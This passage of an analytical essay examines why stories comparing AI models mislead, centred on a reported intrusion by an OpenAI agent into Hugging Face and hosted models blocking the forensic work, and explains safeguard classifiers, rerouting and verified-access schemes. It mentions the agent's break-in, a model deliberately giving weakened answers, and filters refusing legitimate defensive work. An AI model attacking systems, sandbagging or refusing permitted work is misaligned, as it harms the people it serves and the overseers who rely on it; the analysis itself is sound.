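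He takes the phrase "Chinese robber fallacy" from Alyssa Vance, who uses it for attacking one group over a problem that other groups have just as much. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a critic can produce a million true examples without showing that robbery is any more common there than elsewhere. The warning against generalising from a single example doesn't prevent this mistake, because the critic has a million examples.

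Alexander's evidence that selected stories mislead audiences comes from the United States in 2015. In one poll, 58% of likely voters agreed that there was a war on police, although the year was on course to have the second-fewest officers shot dead since 1887. He also asks readers to judge from the stories they have heard whether police brutality is a systemic problem, and then suggests different figures for how many officers the country has, from 100,000 to ten million. Each figure implies a different rate of brutality, and he suspects that most readers have no idea which figure is closest to the truth.

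David Sacks's comparison of American and Chinese models has the same problem. Two accounts of American models refusing security work do not show that Chinese models refuse it less, and a determined searcher might find cases of Chinese models refusing too. But Alexander's argument does not undermine claims that something has happened at all, since each of his cardiologists really did what the reports describe. It is also weaker when the group is small. The number of companies feeding a live intrusion log to a hosted model in July 2026 might have been a few dozen or many thousands, and a single story is much stronger evidence if it was a few dozen.

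It also doesn't apply when someone has searched equally hard on both sides. If Alexander had spent the same effort on a profession of similar size and found a third as many crimes, the difference would have been informative. For AI models, the equivalent would be to look just as hard for cases where GLM-5.2 refused and Claude delivered. That would be worth doing, but the result would still need correcting for the steps that turn a task into a published story.

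### From a task to a published story

The first of these steps is the choice of task. Hugging Face's task involved real attack commands in bulk, which is close to the extreme of what safeguards are meant to catch. A company with more ordinary logs might have had no refusal and no story to publish. The number of tasks and competitors also matters, and an anecdote usually has one of each. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines papers that propose new ways of choosing which input variables a machine-learning model should use. The new method won between 33.3% and 100% of its comparisons, and its win rate was generally higher when the paper used fewer datasets and fewer competing methods. Tests by independent authors gave more mixed results.

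A story of one model beating another depends on someone switching models. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, some participants used different models for different stages of a job or had one model check another's answer. Others stayed with the same model after a poor result, either because it already had their context or because they blamed their own instructions. One participant would "grill the model until it passes the criteria". People who stay with one model produce no such story, even though their eventual success counts in favour of that model.

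A refusal probably prompts more switching than a bad answer does, if only because users always notice a refusal but may not notice that a model has misread a timeline. Medical laboratories face a similar problem with *discrepant analysis*, which evaluates a new test by comparing it with an existing one and running a third test only on the specimens where the two disagree. The third test therefore never catches errors that the first two share. Lipman and Astles (1998) showed in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the method usually makes the new test look better than it is. Similarly, a team that consults a second model only after a visible failure will find all of the first model's refusals but only some of its mistakes. Stories about switching therefore tend to overstate how much of the trouble with AI models comes from refusals.

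Someone must also think the result is worth writing up. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category so that a model can learn to recognise it. In the papers that proposed improved versions, the new method beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when the model being trained is strong. If authors seldom publish a new method that loses, then a reported win has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because almost any published method would come with one, whether or not it was better.

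Stories about AI models are filtered even when the people telling them have no commercial or political motive, because hardly anyone publishes a post to say that their usual model did its usual work. The effect can be large. In the earlier example of a 70% model and a 60% model, the stronger one had 28 decisive wins in every 100 tasks and the weaker one had 18. If people are three times as likely to write about a win for the weaker model because it surprises them, readers will see nearly two stories of the weaker model winning for every one of the stronger model winning.

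Finally, other people have to pass the story on. According to Fortune (2026), a break-in by an autonomous AI would normally have been news in itself, but Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model received even more attention. Fortune also wrote that the company had used this model to detect the attack. A separate system had detected it, so within four days the story already slightly exaggerated the model's role.

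A simulation suggests that selective repetition can badly mislead people even when every repeated result is genuine. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a model in which scientists choose between a treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. The scientists test whichever they favour and share their results. Policy makers, who begin sceptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who forwards only the real results that happen to favour the worse treatment. Under many settings, the scientists came to agree that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. The policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists.

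The simulated policy makers do not adjust for the propagandist's selection of results, and they can count the same result twice, so the model describes a rather credulous reader. But Weatherall and colleagues found that even journalists who try to be fair to both sides can, by accident, have an effect similar to the propagandist's.

### Why the model tried second gets all the wins

The order in which a team tries the models has the most predictable effect. Suppose a team tries B first and turns to A only if B fails. A then never runs on a task that B has completed, so the team can end up with the story "we tried B, it failed, then A worked" but not with one in which B succeeds where A failed.

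The 70% and 60% models show how misleading this can be. If every team starts with the stronger model, 18% of tasks end in a win for the weaker one and none end in a win for the stronger. If nine teams in ten start with the stronger model and the tenth starts with the weaker, 16.2% of tasks end in a win for the weaker model and 2.8% in a win for the stronger, so the weaker model gets 85% of the stories. People tend to start with the model they think is best or already pay for, so that model will appear in many published failures. Dividing each kind of story by the number of teams that started the same way would recover the true figures of 18% and 28%, but the stories don't include those numbers.

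Hugging Face tried the hosted models first and reports no trial in the reverse order, so its investigation could not have ended with Opus beating GLM-5.2. If the hosted models had worked, there would have been no story about models, and if GLM-5.2 had also failed, the team might have had no working model at all. Andrew Ng's team also went from American coding agents to Chinese open-weight models, so his account adds a second case but doesn't correct for the order. The missing evidence would come from teams that ran GLM-5.2 first, perhaps for privacy, found it inadequate and then turned to a hosted model.

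The Hugging Face story still has some value as evidence. Once we know the order, we learn nothing from the second model being the one that won, but we do learn something from there being a win at all, because the first model might have succeeded. The order also matters less for refusals than for quality. A provider's filter presumably doesn't depend on which other models the customer has tried, so the hosted models would probably have blocked the same requests if they had come second.

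A second model that receives only the tasks the first has failed faces harder tasks than average. *RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with models that edit images on instruction. A version of Qwen-Image-Edit passed 73.3% of edits on its first try, but only 43.6% of those that a cheaper model, FLUX.2 [klein], had just failed. One could argue that, in judging quality, a model deserves extra credit for succeeding where another has failed.

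But the same experiments also give a reason to trust such successes less. AI judges decided which edits passed. When one of these judges scored the passing edits on its own, it confirmed 84% to 93% of the first-try passes, but only 51% to 75% of the passes that followed a failure. If good results become rarer among the remaining attempts, a larger share of the apparent successes will be the judge's mistakes. A team that has already lost time to one model and badly wants the next to work may judge just as leniently. Cui and colleagues also found that running FLUX.2 [klein] again on an edit it had just failed worked 14.3% of the time, so a few of the successes people credit to a new model would have happened if they had rerun the old one.

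### The objection that all evidence is selected

Someone who finds the Hugging Face story convincing could object that all evidence is selected. Benchmark designers choose their questions, journals choose their papers, and a critic could dismiss every inconvenient story as filtered and never change their mind. Yudkowsky warned against using filtering as a "Fully General Counterargument" in this way. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, he says that people who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually know their own side's best arguments already. They have no reason to assume that there is more favourable evidence they haven't seen, so the awkward fact still counts against their view.

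This warning is fair, but it applies better to arguments than to frequencies. A supporter of strict safeguards may know every argument for them and still not know how many defenders got the help they asked for last month. Those cases went unreported, so it is reasonable for that person to want the number before deciding what one refusal means.

Selecting which cases to report biases a comparison between two models only when the selection depends on the outcome. Suppose a tester chooses twenty attack logs, runs both models on all of them and publishes every result. The tester has left out nearly every attack log in the world, but the same twenty would have appeared in the report whichever model had won. The choice limits what the results cover without favouring either model.

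*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) measured how selective reporting affects rankings. The study took a table of known scores for 30 models, hid about three-quarters of the entries and ranked the models on the rest. Even when it hid entries at random, models moved by an average of 3.7 places from their position in the full ranking. When the chance of keeping an entry depended strongly on the score, they moved by 5.0 to 6.6 places, with the same number of entries left. Favouring high scores and favouring low scores both made the ranking less accurate.

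Many real cases fall between these extremes, and a known bias is much less harmful than a hidden one. If a collector says that a list contains only cases in which a refusal hurt a defender, readers can allow for that bias, just as someone who knows that a reporter mentions only heads can work out the tails. Davis's essay therefore calls blatant cherry-picking "the best kind". It also points out that a lone biased reporter is fairly easy to spot because their reports differ from everyone else's, but that it is harder to notice when honest people all leave out the same things.

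Hugging Face published its disclosure because of the break-in, and would presumably have done so even if the hosted models had worked perfectly. Someone who reads every security disclosure from large technology companies would have seen it either way, so for them the story keeps much of its weight. But someone who first heard of it through Sacks's post would probably never have heard about the incident if Claude had analysed the log without trouble. Reading the disclosure afterwards will correct any errors in the retelling, but it won't change the fact that they heard about the incident because of how it turned out.

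## Who tells these stories and what they gain

People who pass on a story about AI models often stand to gain customers, readers, votes or a higher share price from it. This lowers the likelihood ratio of their reports, mostly because it makes them more likely to report something that did not happen. Suppose a neutral engineer would report a block 90% of the time if it happened and 1% of the time if it did not, while a company that profits from such reports would do so 95% and 10% of the time. The engineer's report multiplies the odds by 90, and the company's by 9.5. The company's report is much weaker evidence, but it would still take a reader from even odds to about a 90% probability that the block happened.

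Most tellers also include some statements that don't serve their interests, or even work against them, and those statements warrant less skepticism.

### Hugging Face's own account

Hugging Face hosts open models, so it gains when companies decide to run such models themselves. That is a reason to discount its general lesson that defenders should keep a capable model ready on their own machines. That interest does not explain why the company disclosed that an intruder had harvested its credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The timeline it published later was even more embarrassing because, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the monitoring system did not raise the urgency of its alerts as it should have, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was running. The company also corrected itself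 in public. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it revised its wording on how long the attack had lasted, and Forlini reported a correction stating that another company, Modal, had not been breached.

Hugging Face's candour about the breach does not make the rest of its account credible. American courts apply a similar principle to confessions. A rule of evidence admits some out-of-court statements that damage the speaker, on the theory that people seldom damage themselves falsely. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the damaging parts of a confession and not the self-serving parts next to them. By that standard, the breach is credible because admitting it hurt Hugging Face, but the statement that hosted models blocked the work gets no such support because it did the company no harm.

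That sentence has a different kind of support. The provider received the requests and could have contradicted a false account, and Hugging Face said it was sending its feedback to the providers concerned. Hugging Face also waited eleven days to name Anthropic, though a company that mainly wanted to hurt a competitor could have done so at once.

### How the story changed in retelling

Some later coverage credited GLM-5.2 with more than Hugging Face had. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it "ran the forensic analysis" with GLM-5.2. Four days later, SiliconANGLE published *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne described the model as "stopping" the agent in its headline, but as helping to "rein in" the agent in its first sentence and analysing data from the hack in its second. China Economic Review's *Chinese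 AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) condensed that story and kept the contrast between headline and text. The News International's *Chinese AI model's role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026) made the stronger claim in its text, crediting the model with helping in "identifying and stopping" the agent. By 3 August, Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) had a page title in which GLM-5.2 "stops" OpenAI's model.

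The dates make it very unlikely that GLM-5.2 ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, by Dubach's account, and GLM-5.2 analyzed the full log of the intruder's actions, which would have been complete only after the attack ended. The analysis may still have helped with the clean-up, since a team can use a list of the credentials an intruder touched to see which ones to replace.

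News outlets gain from attracting readers, which probably explains why the exaggeration appears mostly in headlines and opening lines, while the duller, more accurate verb often appears a paragraph later. The need for readers does not explain why the Reuters story included the view of an analyst who thought the safeguards should stay.

The description of the refusing models changed too. Hugging Face had referred only to "frontier models behind commercial APIs", without giving any model's nationality. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Hugging Face's sentence about GLM-5.2 with "[China-developed]" added in square brackets. The addition was accurate and openly marked, but it introduced a national comparison. Reuters then wrote that "leading US AI models" had declined the task. This turned out to be literally true of Opus and Fable, but both come from one company, and a reader could easily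 take the phrase to mean American models in general.

Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) went a little further in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They wrote that "several US AI models failed" to assist, then discussed a possible American ban on Chinese models and the merits of China's approach to AI governance. The newspaper's clear interest in the story shapes the article's conclusions much more than its account of the facts. In the opening paragraph, they wrote that GLM-5.2 helped "analyze the related data", which is closer to Hugging Face's wording than most headlines elsewhere. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, also repeats the stronger claim in the opening lines, calling the model an "unlikely rescuer",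 but later describes its work only as analysing the attack, tracing abnormal behaviour and supporting the response.

Such stories were useful to politicians. David Sacks wanted fewer limits on American models, and he was right that safeguards had blocked a defender, whether or not that justifies his conclusion. Chen and colleagues report that in the same week, the US technology official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of stealing from Fable to build its model Kimi K3. That story presents Chinese models as copies, and readers again need to separate the alleged facts from the policy they serve.

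One account from the security industry claimed that the switch itself did harm. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, Bianco (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's "primary cloud LLM" had refused and that moving to GLM-5.2 "delayed their response". Hugging Face says it tried more than one hosted model, does not call any of them primary, and mentions no delay. It says the analysis took hours instead of days.

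The two statements about time can both be true, because they have different baselines. Hugging Face compared its analysis agents with the usual way of doing such work. Bianco seems to compare the switch with a case in which the hosted models had worked straight away, and by that baseline the failed attempts and setting up GLM-5.2 must have taken extra time. Nobody has published how much. If it was two hours, the team still finished well ahead of a manual analysis, and the lost time probably delayed its understanding of the attack more than it delayed the end of the attack. So Bianco's "delayed" is a reasonable inference, but Bianco presents it as a reported fact.

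Cisco sells security products, and a story that defenders can't rely on their current tools suits any company in that business. But Bianco also advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. A vendor that only wanted to cause alarm would have little reason to recommend this, since a team that followed the advice might find that its models rarely refuse.

### What makers report about their own models

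Z.ai gained a great deal from the episode without having to tell the story itself. AsiaOne reported that the company had raised about $4 billion in a share sale that month and that its shares had risen nearly ninefold since January. OpenAI had more to lose. When Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to a blog post about giving Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, which changed the subject from refusals to access. But self-interest does not explain why OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack.

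Makers more often publish the comparison themselves, in the report that accompanies a new model. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 such reports on open-weight models. The makers had rerun the rival models under one set-up in only 8 reports and had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere in 22. Tests by a third party appeared in 8. A rival may have earned a copied score with different prompts or limits, while the maker has had months to find the settings that suit its own model, so the comparison can favour the maker without any dishonesty. Language models from Anthropic and OpenAI coded the reports, and one from xAI settled disagreements, so the counts may contain a few errors.

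Outsiders seldom check. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected almost 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% had a score from only one party. There were 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold takes no account of chance variation, and a difference does not show which side was wrong. But makers also gave outsiders little to work with. Where both a maker and a third party had reported a score, the makers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The third parties supplied about a sixth of them. (One of the lead authors works at Hugging Face, which may gain influence from better public reporting but has no obvious reason to want this particular result.)

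The evidence on whether makers' scores are too high is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published scores with its own for one model from each of eight makers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. No gap was statistically significant, but with standard errors of two to three points, a single gap had to reach about five points to qualify. Seven of the eight published scores came from the makers themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. The average gap for the seven was 1.1 points, which is consistent with either no inflation or inflation of about three points.

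Donahue, in *Close, But How Close?*, a 2026 project in the research fellowship SPAR, found a larger gap. Scores reported by a model's maker were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese laboratories. The size of the gap is doubtful, because SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which does not fit 5.0, and only 15 benchmarks had enough overlapping scores to use. The lack of a national difference is also tentative, but it gives no reason to discount only one country's claims.

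*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of model capability from nine benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish scores with estimates from ten on which they don't, and found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting. A laboratory's score can also differ from an independent one without any intent to mislead. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings.

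The independent testers have interests of their own. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and that OpenAI and its partner, Epoch AI, kept the funding quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score on the benchmark.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

A model's provider has some choice over what the public sees, even when someone else runs the contest. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two answers from anonymous models and asks them to vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers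 tested many private variants of a model before a release and published the score of only one. From January to March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

Every score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the best of many scores is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

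In its published reply, Arena objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap between them is ordinary noise. This is right, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a provider that is allowed to keep the higher score and drop the lower one still benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about how much a provider gains. The paper's simulations show a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Most of this disagreement is about how much the variants' scores differ. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5,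 which voting noise alone could plausibly produce. The paper's figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27, which would require real differences between the variants.

If the differences are real, a provider that picks the best variant has found a better model, which Arena calls "a good thing". Singh and colleagues doubt that such a model is better at much beyond pleasing Arena's voters. When they trained a model on a larger share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

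The release of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 supports the doubt. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to the leaderboard's human voters, and the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Benchmark Trap* quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

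Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena accused them of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%, not 8.8%. The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has entered its own models in Arena. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than others. Arena says that any provider may test variants, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Both sides have a stake in the matter, but neither disputes that providers tested variants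 privately and that the scores of unreleased variants stayed unpublished. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, thought Arena missed this point when it first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its May 2025 policy, published under its name at the time (LMArena, 2025), treated a model's score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. The policy also promised a public list of retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April 2026, extends the provisional label to any model that a provider has tested anonymously and then released, until it has "enough fresh votes". Fresh votes remove the luck, but providers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw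 a model before its score is public. Arena has therefore not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score.

### Customer case studies

A customer case study is a maker's account of one customer's success. The maker chooses the customer, as Meta chose among its variants, and usually doesn't disclose how many others it could have written about. Suppose a model saves its users 10% of their time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and 200 customers have measured their savings. The best result will be a saving of about 65%, and a case study about that customer, though true, would be almost useless to the next customer.

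Such accounts also tend to omit failed trials, help from the maker's engineers, discounts, and what the customer used before. Few include a test of a competing model on the same work. The Hugging Face story is better evidence in some of these respects, because Z.ai did not select it and the account includes models that fell short.

Under its Endorsement Guides, the US Federal Trade Commission assumes that when an advertisement features a customer's experience with an important aspect of a product, people will take it as what customers can generally expect. The advertiser needs evidence that customers generally get such results, or must clearly state the results they do generally get. Until 2009 advertisers could rely on a disclaimer such as "results not typical". The Commission removed that option after testing such disclaimers and finding that readers still took the experiences as representative.

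Z.ai therefore could not safely use Hugging Face's "hours instead of days" in U.S. advertising unless it knew what other users achieved. The guides are not binding law, though, and to act on them the Commission has to show that an advertisement was deceptive. Its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials is binding, but it covers fake and misleading ones, not true but unusual stories. The guides also don't cover independent praise. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the news stories were advertisements for Z.ai, so nobody had to say whether the result was typical.

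### What buyers can infer from silence

An argument from economics suggests that selective reporting should give way to full disclosure if buyers treat silence as bad news. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what the seller says. For example, ten makers might have models that score 1 through 10 on a test of usefulness to defenders. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so every maker with a 6 or more does better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent maker has at most a 5 and assume an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish as well. This continues until only the maker with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

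The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information, and with AI models they often don't. A missing score may mean that nobody ran the test, or that the maker ran it and kept the result private. Suppose each of the ten makers has a 50% chance of having run the test. Buyers can no longer assume the worst about a silent maker, so the process stops early. Makers that ran it and scored 4 or less stay silent, and buyers rate a silent model at about 4.6. A maker can also protect itself by not testing.

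Buyers must also be able to check what they hear. A published score may be the best of 27, and Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat them. And buyers must be suspicious enough when information is missing. In a laboratory experiment published by Jin, Luca and Martin in 2021, people who received no report from a sender guessed too generously about what the sender was hiding, and senders took advantage of this.

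People also disagree about whether a high refusal rate is bad news. A security team wants a low rate on requests that contain attack code, while a government worried about misuse may want a high one. Detailed figures could also show attackers which requests get through. A model's maker might therefore keep its refusal rate private whether it was high or low. Anthropic's silence when Reuters asked for comment is weak evidence for the same reason, and the company may also have been protecting a customer's confidentiality.

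Milgrom's argument is also about sellers, but users hold much of the missing evidence in this case. A security team whose hosted model analysed an intrusion without trouble in July 2026 has no product to promote by reporting the success. Reporting it would also reveal the intrusion, and no buyer will think less of the team for keeping quiet.

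## The model, its safeguards and the route of access

Even a complete and impartial set of stories would be hard to interpret, because people use "the model refused" for several different events. In its first account of the July case, Hugging Face said its requests were blocked, and in its second it said the models refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses "blocked" again. "Refused" suggests that the model's training was the cause, while "blocked" suggests a separate filter, which a provider can adjust without changing the model.

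### From the request to the reply

A user reaches a hosted model by an *access path*, which consists of the provider, the type of account, the filters, the routing and the settings. The user's software sends a message with credentials that identify an account. The provider checks what that account may do and how strictly to screen it. The model starts to process the message while a filter examines the exchange. If the filter finds nothing wrong, the user gets the model's reply, which may itself be a polite no. If it does, the provider's software returns an error or passes the message to another model. "The model refused" can therefore mean any of these:

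- The account lacked permission for this kind of work.
- A filter blocked the request.
- The provider's software sent the request to a different model.
- The model declined in its own words, as its training had taught it to.

Claude Fable 5, one of the models Hugging Face tried, shows how the filter and the rerouting work. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the two models have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Anthropic gave a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos with the relevant safeguards lifted.

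Anthropic screens Fable's traffic for hacking in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained for the purpose. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. When an exchange is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice saying so. The API by default returns no answer, only a reason and a category for the block, but developers can opt in to having another model answer.

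AsiaOne's statement that Fable routes security queries to an older model is therefore right for the apps but not for the API's default setting. Hugging Face used commercial APIs, so unless it had turned the fallback on, each block from Fable's filter would have come back with a category attached. If Hugging Face kept those responses, it could count how many of its failures were blocks and how many were refusals by the model itself.

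Rerouting is the easiest of the four events to misread, because the user still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's help text, as quoted by Constellation Research, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. One flagged message early in a long session can therefore cause Opus to answer the rest, including questions that Fable would have answered. Andrew Ng's team saw Claude Code attempt a switch that sounds like this mechanism. If so, the team encountered Fable's routing, and the output that followed would have been evidence about Opus.

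How much performance a user loses to rerouting depends on the task, and the loss can be very large. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials with its safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone who gave Fable the same task in the app, and whose requests all went to Opus, would see a success rate of about 9% at best, although Fable's own weights can reach 88%. On another test, which asked models to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, the rates were much closer, at 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. Neither test resembles reading an attack log.

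Filters can also act late. Anthropic ran Fable's safeguards on 410 attempts at a benchmark called ExploitBench, in which models build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407, but only after 27 turns on average. A user can therefore get a good deal of work out of a model before being blocked, which may be why Hugging Face said the refusals covered "a large part" of the job instead of all of it.

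That test measured how well the filter catches attackers, not how often it mistakes defenders for them. The nearest public figure is Anthropic's statement, reported by Fortune (2026) at the launch, that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable. But if one session in fifty involves security work, the filter could interrupt every one of them and the 95% figure would still be true. Anthropic expected some mistakes. It wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner and would improve precision afterwards, and its spokeswoman told Fortune that "some benign requests" might "end up being blocked initially". Hugging Face's investigation took place about five weeks after the launch.

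Safeguards can also change quickly, so an anecdote about a hosted model needs a date as well as the model's name. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable at first gave deliberately weakened answers about building frontier AI. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced this with a fallback to Opus. A weakened answer is worse evidence than a refusal, because a user who takes it for the model's best effort will underrate the model. The filter for security work changed more slowly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5, flagged exchanges still fell back to Opus 4.8, but less often than on Fable.

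Refusals that come from training are harder to document, because from the outside they look like ordinary text. The clearest evidence that they are separate from filters comes from the test that led to the break-in. OpenAI switched off the classifiers and also reduced its models' tendency to refuse, which would have been unnecessary if the classifiers had been the only obstacle.

### What trusted access changes

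Several providers now relax their safeguards for customers whose identity they have checked. When OpenAI extended its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to GPT-5.5, it explained that approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers. Requests that could cause real harm stay restricted. Hugging Face joined the scheme only after the break-in, so, at least for OpenAI, its July experience is evidence about what unapproved customers could do.

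OpenAI has since released specialised security models as well as adjusting its filters. In August 2026 it divided its security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users that is much less likely to refuse authorised vulnerability research (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a successor in November, trained to find and validate vulnerabilities while staying within the limits researchers set. Two security teams that both say they "used OpenAI" may therefore have used differently trained models behind different filters.

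Anthropic's scheme is more relevant because the models that refused were Anthropic's. An earlier Anthropic help page describes it as a free programme, open by application, for Opus and Sonnet. It let professionals continue with dual-use work (work that could serve attack or defence), which the safeguards block by default. The programme did not include Fable. When Anthropic launched Fable in June, it recommended Opus 4.8 with this verified access for dual-use work. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore have applied for a more permissive Opus in July. It is not public whether Hugging Face had applied or knew that it could.

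Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, sets out the current rules. There are now three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The higher tiers are for organisations that test systems by attacking them. Approved users get versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with adjusted safeguards, but Anthropic warns that these users may still encounter "some model refusals and classifier blocks" during permitted work.

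Two days is slow in an emergency, even though it is fast for a vetting process. Hugging Face's whole log analysis took hours. A team that applied on the day it found an intruder could easily finish the investigation by other means before hearing back, so verified access, like a self-hosted model, mainly helps teams that arranged it beforehand.

Approval also applies only to a particular account. A company's Claude account and its API account count as separate organisations, so each needs its own approval. In the API console, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace other than the default one. An engineer at an approved company who works in the wrong workspace will get the same blocks as someone without approval, and may well tell people that verified access doesn't work.

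Access also depends on the platform. Anthropic limits the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to models, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged traffic that the programme normally requires. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that most prompts to Claude Opus were blocked. Anthropic's form had sent the user back to Cursor, and a reply in the thread said that Cursor was still working on verification and would offer it to enterprise customers first. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes Helton's easier experience with Anthropic's own coding tool, where the block notice linked to the application form and approval for dual-use work came a few days after registering. Both users could accurately have said that Claude refused their security work,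 although Cursor did not yet offer a way to get the block lifted.

Not every legitimate defender can get access. Anthropic may turn an organisation down because it can't confirm who the organisation is, because of the legal environment the organisation works in, or because someone might compel the organisation to share its access. Defenders who are turned down get the model with its standard filter.

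### The same model on different hosts

Any company can host an open-weight model, and the same parameters can give different results on different hosts. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a range of hosts, using problems from a mathematics competition. Several hosts scored 93.3%. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%, and a Microsoft engineer explained that an older version of the serving software had not applied the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. Another host scored 36.7%. It specialised in compressed models, which store parameters more compactly to save memory and money, and Simon Willison thought this helped to explain the result. A user of that host could have truthfully reported that gpt-oss-120b failed at mathematics problems, even though the same model did well on them elsewhere.

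A model's own developer can make such mistakes too. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Two customers who used the model that day could therefore have given conflicting but accurate reports of its quality.

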